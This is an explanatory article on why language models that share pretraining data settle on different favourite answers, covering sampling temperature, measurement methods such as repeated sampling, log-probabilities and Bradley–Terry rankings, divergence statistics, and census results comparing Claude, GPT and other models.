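# Why language models that share pretraining data develop different stable preferences

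## What it means for a model to have a favourite answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Although the picks are random, many models give the same answer nearly every time to a question with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a cheese". Another model from the same developer, trained on much the same text, may give a different answer just as consistently, or may have no consistent answer.

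In July 2025 a commenter on an online forum reasoned that people are split fairly evenly between liking to be the "big spoon" (the one behind when cuddling) and the "little spoon", so the training text should be too. Yet two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4, reportedly chose little spoon "100% of the time" with random sampling switched on, while Claude Sonnet 4, "which presumably has the same training data", alternated about equally. The report was informal and gave neither the number of runs nor the exact prompt. The thread was discussing whether engineers had steered the models toward particular outcomes, and another participant replied that two models disagreeing does not show that anyone intended the disagreement. That seems right, because an answer Anthropic trained in on purpose would look the same from outside as an unplanned side effect of training for something else.

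Here, "preference" refers only to behaviour. A model that answers "gouda" in 95 of 100 runs has a preference for gouda, whatever happens inside it. A preference is idiosyncratic if comparable models do not share it, and many strong preferences are shared. When Parikh (2026) put 96 one-word questions to 105 models in *The One-Word Census*, "oak" made up 95% of all the trees they named, so a model that always answers "oak" is typical. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, gave "gouda" for cheese and "mango" for fruit in all eight runs, and its answers overall were measurably further from the common ones than those of its sibling Claude Sonnet 5.

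The commenter's premise also needs some care. A population splits on the spoon question, but one person will probably give the same answer from one day to the next. Whether a model should resemble the population or one person in it depends on how far along it is in training.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model receives a long run of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of fully open models, also called Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens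 of "midtraining" on material such as code and mathematics and a shorter stage for long documents. These steps produce the base model, and for the larger of the two models they took about 47 of the project's 56 days.

Pretraining pushes a model to match the proportions in its training text. Suppose that in the relevant sentences half the writers continue with "little" and half with "big", and the model gives "little" a probability of q. Its average penalty is then −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = ½. For any other split, the best q is likewise the share of writers who chose "little". So a well-trained base model should be close to even on spoons if the commenter is right about the text, which nobody in the thread checked. (What people write about cuddling need not match what they like.) Base models are also not always trained on raw text alone. Ettinger and colleagues, for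 example, deliberately put example instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training.

After pretraining, post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes as learning to imitate example dialogues. The model still learns by prediction, but now from a much smaller set of replies, written or selected to sound like one helpful assistant. Preference optimisation follows. The model is trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one judged better than the other, and learns to favour the better one; a common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the replies that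 scored well. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from a second model that estimates what human judges would like.

Developers vary this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues ran all three stages for their Instruct and Think models. They also made RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI (training guided by a set of written principles) and "the training of selected character traits".

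Little of this training is likely to concern cheese or cuddling. But each stage changes the same weights, so training on coding or politeness can change how likely the model is to name a particular cheese, even if nobody checks for this. Laubrock describes an influential view that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of reply. If so, favourite answers are a matter of style. The pretraining data covers both the big spoon and the little spoon, and later training affects which one the model picks when asked.

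### How a model draws an answer

To produce a token, the model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, written z. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the service provider chooses at the time of use. It does not affect what the model has learned. In the formula from *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Higher values flatten the distribution toward equal shares for every token, and lower values sharpen it until, at 0, the most likely token comes up every time. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that a higher temperature always increases uncertainty for a single choice, though this can fail over a whole generated text. It also shows that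 no temperature changes the order of the options, so if "little" leads at 1, it leads at every other setting too.

When a model chooses between two options at temperature 1, the probability of each depends only on the gap between their logits. If the logit for "little" is 5 higher than for "big", the probability of "little" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%, and "big" would turn up less than once in a hundred runs on average. If the gap is 0, each option has a probability of 50%.

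Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, is the usual measure of how spread out such a distribution is. It is 0 bits when the model gives the same answer every time, 1 bit for a fair coin, and 6.64 bits when all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are equally likely.

| Logit gap between two options | Leader's share at T = 0.5 | Leader's share at T = 1 | Leader's share at T = 2 | Entropy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
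| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.06 bits |

A gap of 5 is nothing exotic. It means odds of about 148 to 1, and a model needs odds at least that long whenever a question has one right answer. What is odd is to find them on a matter of taste. (Real answers often run to several tokens, and a model can phrase "little spoon" in many ways. The share of an answer is then the sum over all the phrasings, but a one-word reply comes close to the simple case.)

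A model that repeats itself at temperature 1 is still drawing at random, but from lopsided probabilities. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each at temperature 1. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 42 all thirty times. OpenAI's GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

A model could also appear to have a favourite answer because the service stores its first reply and sends it again. Bruckner checked for this using response times, since a stored reply should arrive almost instantly. Of 2,040 cases in which a model gave only one answer to a question, 14 had replies that were unusually fast for that model, and none of those was near-instant. Stored replies therefore do not explain the pattern, at least on the one service Bruckner tested.

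In 2025 Anthropic's documentation gave a temperature range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, so the spoon test, if the commenter ran it as described, used the most random setting available. According to the same documentation, even a temperature of 0 would not make results fully repeatable. Later models no longer have this control; Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Parikh, who requested a temperature of 1 throughout, also warns that providers do not honour such requests uniformly. For many current models, "at temperature 1" therefore describes the setting a tester requested, which may not be the one used.

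### What "the same family" can mean

The commenter presumes that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the same training data, and so finds their disagreement strange. But people who call two models siblings may mean any of three relationships, and these lead to quite different expectations.

Two models can share pretraining data without sharing weights. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base models were both trained on the collection that Ettinger and colleagues call Dolma 3, but they are separate networks, each trained from its own starting point. Anthropic's description of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is consistent with this relationship. It lists the same mix of sources for both: public web text up to March 2025, licensed data, data from contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated itself. The description does not specify whether both models were trained on the same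 documents in the same proportions, or whether they share any weights. Opus 3 came out in 2024, so it cannot have been trained on the newest of that text. If the spoon report is accurate, the two models that agreed had different data while the two that disagreed had similar data, which is hard to explain if the pretraining text alone determines the answer.

A shared base model is a much closer tie. Ettinger and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 Instruct, Think and RL-Zero from the same base weights, so any difference between the three must have arisen afterwards. Models from different organisations can also share base weights. The models listed in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) include Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from a Mistral base model, and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 is therefore more closely related to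 Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant than to Olmo, which the Allen Institute also made.

Here, "family" means a brand, the models that one developer releases under one name line. A brand guarantees very little about which weights produce an answer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 as two products with "the same underlying model" and different safeguards. Fable 5 also passes requests on certain sensitive topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so replies under one name can come from two sets of weights. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, gave answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two batches of answers from a single model typically are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match and makes no accusation. Careful work therefore uses the checkpoint, one fixed set of weights, as its unit, because a product name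 may come to refer to different weights.

Outsiders can seldom tell which relationship holds between two closed models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose, and they averaged 41 points out of 100. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category that covers basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. Anthropic was not among them, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

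Downloadable weights help only in part. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, yet all ranked in the bottom half of the Stanford ranking, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model to compare it with. The cleanest tests use models whose developers also publish the intermediate versions. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, anyone can download the base model, the version after SFT, the version after DPO and the final one, and put the same question about cheese to each. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists similar series of versions for Tülu 3 and for four sizes of OLMo 2. These models are smaller than the Claude and GPT models behind most of the anecdotes, and their makers used different recipes, so we can only infer that a result applies to the closed models. That is still better than guessing what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 have in common.

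### Two questions in one

The spoon comment combines two questions that need separate explanations. One is why a model's probabilities are so lopsided when several answers would do, and the other is why sibling models lean toward different answers. The anecdote bears mostly on the first question, because Sonnet 4, as described, had no favourite, so the models differed in how concentrated their answers were. Two siblings that each gave the same answer every time, but a different answer from each other, would raise both questions.

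Later training can turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer without changing its direction. Suppose one sibling leaves an early stage of training with 55% on "little" and 45% on "big", and the other with the reverse. The logit gap is about 0.2 in each, in opposite directions, and it would take a few hundred samples from each model to notice any difference. If later training multiplies both gaps by 25, each sibling ends up giving one answer 99.3% of the time, and they give opposite answers.

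A later stage of training can also create a tilt where there was none, or reverse one. It can push every model toward the same popular answer, as seems to have happened with oak, so that each model's answers are strongly concentrated but the siblings don't differ. Researchers call the general narrowing mode collapse, and it is often given as the whole explanation when somebody notices a model repeating itself. Mode collapse may well explain why Fable 5 gives the same cheese eight times out of eight, but it doesn't explain why that cheese is gouda.

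## How to measure a model's answer distribution

When Claude Fable 5 names gouda eight times out of eight, its probability of giving that answer might be 99% or 75%, because eight answers are only a sample. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot look up that probability. Researchers estimate it by repeating the question, reading the model's token probabilities, asking the model to state a distribution, or making it choose between two answers at a time. These methods do not always agree, partly because they measure different things.

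### Repeating the question

The most direct method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Each run needs a new conversation so the model cannot see its earlier replies. This method works with any model that returns text, and it measures the answers a user would get. It is also cheap for short answers. Bruckner collected 326,047 responses for $34.44.

Repeated sampling takes many calls to measure the probabilities of rare answers. In a pilot for a study of travel choices, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times at temperature 1 to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare in 97% of the calls and Chicago Midway in the rest. Huang and colleagues abandoned this method because they wanted probabilities for 300 airports, which would have taken thousands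 of calls. The 300 calls were enough, however, to show whether the model had a favourite.

### Reading token probabilities

If a developer publishes the weights, or the service returns log-probabilities, a researcher can read the probabilities without drawing any samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, did this with GPT-4o after telling it to answer according to a given distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The gap between the top two logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. Turning that into 70/30 would require a temperature near 17, but the service allows at most 2. In practice, a researcher could not distinguish a gap of 14 from a gap of 16 by repeated sampling, because both produce the same answer almost every time.

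The same word can correspond to several tokens. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked models to complete sentences about drawing a coloured marble from a bag. They added up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, and then measured the total probability of all the valid colours. This total was only 0.30 to 0.54 for base models, since raw text can continue in many ways, but far higher for most of the assistant versions. Comparing a base model with its assistant version therefore mixes a change in preference with a change in how likely the model is to answer the question at all. Parikh avoids this problem by comparing only about six candidate answers per category and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, but this ignores every answer that isn't on the list.

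Answers of several tokens require more computation. For their 300 airport codes, Huang and colleagues put the number of passes through the model at 300 to 900 per distribution. The method is unavailable for many recent closed models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Log-probabilities from these models would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model that reasons first draws its answer from probabilities that depend on the reasoning it has just written.

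### Asking the model to state a distribution

Researchers can also ask a model for the whole distribution in a single call, with a probability for every option. Huang and colleagues used this method. Llama-3.3-70B named two different airports across 300 separate calls, but listed about 34 when asked for probabilities.

The answer distribution a model describes can be far from the one it produces. Jang and colleagues measured how far each was from a target distribution using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o drew one answer per call, its average distance from the requested distribution was between 0.43 and 0.52 under eight sets of instructions. When it described the distribution instead, the distance was 0.03. This comparison somewhat overstates how accurate the descriptions are, since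 the prompt had specified the target and the model mostly had to repeat it. On 100 opinion-survey questions, where the model had to estimate how Americans had answered, the distance was 0.22 for stated distributions and 0.46 for simulated respondents.

Small models show the same split. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe human populations better than they simulate them, while models tuned on human behaviour tend to be better at simulating than describing.

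A model's stated distribution is therefore decent evidence of what it has learned about people's choices, but a poor guide to its own answers. For example, a model that answers "gouda" every time it is asked to pick a cheese might well report a plausible distribution over several cheeses when asked how often it would pick each one.

### Choosing between pairs

A tester can also ask "Which do you prefer, gouda or brie?" for many pairs and work out a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

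P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If θ is the log of an item's strength π, the win probability is a two-option softmax at temperature 1, with θ in place of the logits. A fitting program adjusts the strengths until the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses the related Thurstonian model, in which each item's appeal follows a normal distribution across comparisons.

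Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ranked 200 films this way, using 20,000 comparisons for each of eight models. Rankings from five runs correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 on average, depending on the model. Asking the models to name a film would have produced only a few of those titles. But the testers supply the list, and a film can win most of its comparisons even if the model never names it unprompted. As Jee and Shaw point out, a film can also win because the other film is weak.

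A single ranking may be too simple to describe a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave models dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle: it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models and four tasks, inconsistencies of this kind were nearly always too large for any single ranking with random noise to explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Cycles were less of a problem in Jee and Shaw's study of film preferences, where only 4% to 13% of triples formed one, compared with 25% for coin flips. Whether a single ranking is adequate seems to depend on the task and the model, so it is worth counting the cycles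 before quoting a ranking.

The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses, sometimes by a lot. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked about every pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever personal name came first 82% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 52% of the time. With invented city names, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time. *Who can we trust?*, a 2026 paper on models as judges, averages the results from the two orders before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. *LLMAdBench* (2026) instead estimates the effect of order as a factor, e^δ, that multiplies the strength of the first option. For two names that Haiku would otherwise choose equally often, 82% would mean a factor of about 4.6.

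The order of the options can affect a model's answer to the spoon question, which names two, but not to "Name a cheese", which names none. If the spoon question ended with the little spoon, a model that always chose the last option mentioned would appear to strongly prefer it. We can't rule this out without the commenter's exact prompt.

### Three measures

The simplest summary of repeated answers is the modal share, the count of the most frequent answer divided by the number of runs:

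modal share = max_a n_a / n

Small samples tend to overestimate the modal share, which is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer. A model split evenly between two answers will show an average modal share of 64% over eight runs, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

To compare two models, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With H for entropy in bits, and m for the average of the distributions p and q,

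JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Suppose one sibling answers "little" 90% of the time and "big" 10%, and the other does the reverse. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each sibling's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Reportedly, Claude Opus 4 always said "little" and Claude Sonnet 4 alternated evenly between the two words, which gives a JSD of 0.31 bits. The JSD alone doesn't show whether two models have different favourites or only one has a favourite, so each model's most common answer should be reported with it.

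Published values also use different scales. Huang and colleagues warn that some of their tables use natural logarithms, one uses base 2, and others give the square root of the divergence. Our 0.53 bits would be 0.37 with natural logarithms, or 0.73 as the square root of the base-2 value.

The third measure, surprisal, compares a model with the whole field. Parikh scores each answer a by how often all the other models gave it:

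s(a) = −log₂[(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose 104 other models give eight answers each, 832 in all, with 20 distinct trees among them. If 790 of the answers are "oak", then "oak" scores 0.11 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

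The calculation excludes the model's own answers but includes those of other models in its family. This could make a large family look more conventional than it is, but the ranking hardly changed when Parikh excluded the whole family (correlation 0.993). A bigger problem for our purposes is that a model with no favourite answer can score high just by varying its answers. Across the 105 models, surprisal correlated at 0.85 with the number of distinct answers per run. Parikh therefore also computes a version that uses only each model's most frequent answer.

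### The noise floor

Two batches of answers from the same model will rarely match exactly. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one batch of eight might come out 5 to 3 and the next 3 to 5, which gives a JSD of 0.05 bits. The JSD is much larger when there are many possible answers. Two batches of fifteen numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 would barely overlap, and their JSD would typically exceed 0.8 bits.

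The remedy is to measure how much a model's answers vary between samples before comparing it with another model. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, taking alternate runs so that both halves covered the same period. The median JSD was 0.075 bits between halves from the same model and 0.489 bits between halves from different models. Both comparisons used halves because larger samples are less noisy. Parikh used the same method to check for change over time. Between July and early autumn 2026, the pooled answers of 41 models moved by 0.031 bits per category, but two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028, so there was no sign of real change.

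When the correct distribution is known, as with a coin of stated bias, there is no need for a second half of the samples. Arabi and colleagues calculate how far a perfect sampler would deviate from that distribution by chance with the same number of draws, and subtract that amount from the model's deviation.

### What a few samples can show

If a model gives an answer other than its favourite with probability x, it gives its favourite n times in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for x gives the largest x compatible with n identical answers at 95% confidence.

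| Identical answers in a row | Other answers could still make up |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Fable 5's eight "gouda" answers are thus compatible with a model that names another cheese in almost a third of its conversations. But eight runs per model are enough to detect a stark contrast between two siblings. If one answers "gouda" all eight times and the other answers "cheddar" all eight times, randomly shuffling the sixteen answers would produce such a clean split only about once in 6,400 shuffles. If the second model instead answers "gouda" five times, the difference is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large appears in one shuffle out of five.

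This arithmetic holds for a question chosen in advance, but not for the most striking row picked from a long table. If a model were evenly split between two answers in each of the 96 categories of the One-Word Census, and each category were run eight times, there would be a 53% chance of getting eight identical answers in at least one category.

One defence is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, and Blumer and colleagues applied it to 183 of them. The gouda–cheddar split would survive a correction for 96 categories, but not if the tester had also searched all 5,460 pairs of models in the census for the best example. Choosing which models to include can also make a chance pattern look significant. In one of Parikh's analyses, a trend across releases was not significant with the Claude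 models included (p = 0.42) but was significant without them (p = 0.014), and Parikh notes that the exclusion was made after the fact. Bruckner registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main run and kept the pilot data out of the tests. For a single surprising preference, the easiest safeguard is to collect a fresh sample.

### Settings that change the result

Serving routes often ignore the requested temperature. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, the answers on 47 of 105 routes were about as varied as before. These included the routes for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward. The test counted a route as compliant only if the number of distinct answers per run fell by at least 0.05, so it may have wrongly counted some routes as noncompliant because their answers already varied little.

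Several newer models don't let users change the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, as Opus 4.7 does, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who requested 0.1 got an error message saying only the default of 1 was allowed. Researchers can't use temperature 0 to separate such a model's favourite answer from random variation, so they have to sample it repeatedly.

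The results also depend on whether a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as many current models can. In the census, 25 models let the user turn reasoning off. Their mean surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers by default. Bruckner asked for reasoning to be off for every model, and had to discard 2,486 responses because providers ignored the request. Parikh's and Bruckner's figures for the same model may therefore describe different behaviour.

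Figures for the same model may also differ between providers. OpenRouter passes requests on to various hosting companies, and Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that supposedly served the same model. Averaged over all the questions, their median JSD was 0.227, against a noise floor of 0.140 and a median of 0.463 between different models. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. There could be an innocent cause, such as an updated version or weights that a provider has rounded to save memory. Parikh saw a similar gap after running Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally with rounded weights. It scored 3.57 bits, against 1.90 through OpenRouter, and the two versions had the same most frequent answer in only 58 of 96 categories. Two sibling models on different hosts could therefore easily differ for reasons unrelated to training.

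### Refusals and spelling

Before counting answers, the tester must decide which replies count as the same answer. Parikh converts replies to lower case, merges plurals and spelling variants, and keeps only the last word, so that "A common color is blue" becomes "blue". This works well for the census, but it would reduce "big spoon" and "little spoon" to "spoon". Bruckner keeps the first word instead, which would distinguish the two spoons but fail on a reply that begins with "A common color". These details tend to average out in a large survey, but they can decide the result when testing one claimed preference.

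Refusals raise a similar problem. If a model declines to choose in 90 of 100 runs and says "little spoon" in the other ten, its modal share is 100% of the valid answers but only 10% of the runs. Bruckner records refusals, empty replies and invalid answers separately and leaves them out of the comparison. Across the study, 97.6% of replies were valid, but only 60.6% were valid for one model that often answered in full sentences. Chawla and colleagues allow for models that decline to choose or say they are picking at random. They assume that the choice is a coin flip with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Either approach is reasonable as long as the report gives the number of refusals.

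### A protocol for two siblings

Suppose someone claims that model A's favourite cheese is gouda and its sibling B's is not. Here is one fair way to test that claim.

1. Write down the exact prompt and what would count as success, for example that A says "gouda" in at least 80% of runs and B in at most 20%. Do not reuse the answers that prompted the claim.
2. Use the same provider, system prompt and reasoning setting for both models, and request temperature 1 where the service allows it. Record the exact version of each model and the date.
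3. Ask each model 100 times, in a new conversation each time, alternating between A and B so that any change in the service affects both. If the question names its options, use each order in half of the runs. A hundred runs will pin down a strong favourite, but near an even split the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points.
4. Sort the replies by rules fixed beforehand, with refusals and invalid answers in categories of their own.
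5. Report each model's modal answer and its share of all runs, with a confidence interval. For 97 goudas out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%.
6. Compute the JSD between half of A's answers and half of B's, and compare it with the JSD between two halves of each model's own answers. Then shuffle the labels A and B at random 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one.
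7. Put the same question to a dozen or more models from other developers. If most of them also say "gouda", A's preference is strong but not idiosyncratic, and B is the one that needs explaining.
8. Repeat the test with a few rewordings and, if possible, at a second provider. If the gouda disappears with the change of provider, look at how the companies serve the model before looking for a cause in its training.

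## How much models from one family differ

Asking two siblings a single question can't show how common such disagreements are. That requires asking many models many questions, and the two largest attempts date from 2026. Bruckner wanted a cheap way to check whether an online service really runs the model it advertises, and Parikh wanted to measure how alike models' answers are. Neither set out to study siblings, but both included many models from the same families.

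### Two censuses

In July 2026 Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks, such as flipping a coin, naming a favourite number or picking a random colour, animal or city. Each task came in four languages, which made 40 questions. Bruckner aimed for 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, and used the system prompt to tell the models to answer in a single word.

Across all combinations of model and question, the model's most common answer made up a median of 71% of its responses, and the median entropy was 1.00 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Different models also concentrated on different answers, so the typical JSD between two models was more than six times the noise floor.

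Most of these tasks ask for a random pick, though, which is not quite the same as asking for a preference. A model that always gives the same number when asked for a random one is failing to follow the instruction, whether or not it also prefers that number. Claude 3 Haiku named 42 as its favourite number in 28 of 30 runs, but gave 42 only ten times when asked for a random number up to 100.

Parikh's questions come closer to plain preference. The One-Word Census asked 105 models to name one item in each of 96 categories, such as trees, cheeses, painters and virtues. Each model answered each question eight times with no system prompt, which yielded 78,348 valid answers between July and early October 2026. Average surprisal ran from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, with the next highest score at 3.68. Each additional bit means that a model's answers are half as likely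 among the other models. The GPT models ranged from 1.24 to 2.06 bits and the Claude models from 1.00 to 2.29, which is almost half of the full range without Phi-4.

These scores measure how much a model differs from the whole group of models, not how much it differs from another model in its family. Two models from the same family could both score 2 bits and never give the same answer. We have to compare their answers directly to see which models differ from each other.

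### Siblings with different favourites

Bruckner released the raw data, and the website Tosea republishes the English and Chinese answers model by model. The table below gives English answers from its *Claude Sonnet 5 Behavioral Fingerprint* and the matching entries for Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Tosea's summaries list a "favorite color" for each model, but the models were asked for a random color.

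| Model | Favourite number | Random number, 1–100 | Random colour | Random animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 (30) | 47 (28) | blue (30) | elephant (30) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 (23) | 73 (17) | blue (30) | elephant (24) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no English data | 42 (25) | blue (20) | giraffe (11) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 (28) | 42 (10) | blue (14) | giraffe (16) |
| GPT-4.1 | no English data | 47 (22) | cerulean (11) | giraffe (16) |
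| GPT-5.1 | 7 (30) | 57 (10) | cerulean (16) | okapi (15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 (30) | 57 (25) | blue (29) | octopus (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 (30) | 47 (16) | blue (27) | otter (29) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 (30) | 47 (19) | blue, purple (15 each) | giraffe (12) |

*Most frequent answer, with the number of times the model gave it in 30 runs.*

Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 differ most clearly when asked for a random number. Sonnet 5 gave 47 in 28 runs and Haiku 4.5 gave 42 in 25, a difference of 0.66 bits. Chance cannot explain this difference, even though we picked the pair because it was striking. If we shuffled the sixty answers between the two models, a gap this large in their use of 47 would turn up about once in 700 million shuffles. Unlike in the spoon anecdote, both models have a strong favourite and the favourites differ.

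The GPT models also differ in which animals they prefer. GPT-5.4 picked an otter 29 times out of 30, while GPT-5.2 preferred an octopus and GPT-5.1 an okapi, though less consistently. These models came out one after another, so the differences could reflect changes in OpenAI's data or methods.

The agreement in the table is as notable as the differences. Every GPT model with English data on the favourite number gave 7 in all thirty runs. The nine models also answered 7 in 265 of 270 runs when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Even on the larger range, where the siblings disagree, five of the 100 possible numbers (37, 42, 47, 57 and 73) account for 263 of the 270 answers. So the siblings differ mostly in which of these five numbers they give.

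Meta's small Llama 3.2 models also gave very different answers when asked for a random colour. The *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct Behavioral Fingerprint* lists blue in all 30 runs for the 1-billion-parameter model, while the *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct Behavioral Fingerprint* lists magenta in 26 of 30 for the 3-billion-parameter model. But the larger model is one of those whose answers depended on the host. Bruckner found that the versions served by Cloudflare and Parasail were 0.716 bits apart on average, further than two different models usually are. The magenta shouldn't be attributed to training until the question has been repeated at a known host.

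### Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models

In the One-Word Census, Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 bits and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19. Parikh tested the 0.57-bit difference by shuffling the two models' labels within each category 10,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap that large. Fable 5's replies differed from the most common answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for Sonnet 5.

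Fable 5's answers varied only slightly more than Sonnet 5's. Over eight runs, Fable 5 averaged 1.6 different answers per category and Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Both models usually repeat the same answer, but Fable 5 more often repeats one other than the usual one, as it did with gouda and mango.

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, so release date cannot explain the differences between them. Luna scored 1.60 bits, Sol 1.94 and Terra 1.99, and the gap between Sol and Luna also passed the shuffling test. Luna gave the most conventional answers of the three but varied them the most, averaging 2.0 different answers in eight runs against 1.6 for Terra. Terra's higher score must therefore come from which answers it gives rather than how much it varies them.

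Parikh calls these two cases exceptions that the census "detects and does not explain". OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about the models to tell whether the versions share a base model, and the names do not suggest a pattern. The order among the Claude models reversed in the later releases, with Sonnet 5.5 differing more from most other models than Fable 5.1 did.

### A firm favourite or a wide spread

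Two different habits can produce nearly the same surprisal score. Suppose that 80% of all models' answers for cheese are "cheddar", 15% are "gouda" and rarer cheeses have 1% or less each. A model that always says "gouda" scores −log₂ 0.15, or about 2.74 bits. A second model says "cheddar" 60% of the time and otherwise names cheeses with a 1% share, so it averages 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 6.64, or about 2.85 bits. The first model has an uncommon favourite, while the second has the usual favourite but names it less often than average.

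Greedy decoding (running a model at temperature 0) distinguishes the two. The first model still outputs "gouda" and stays at 2.7 bits, while the second outputs "cheddar" every time and drops to 0.3 bits.

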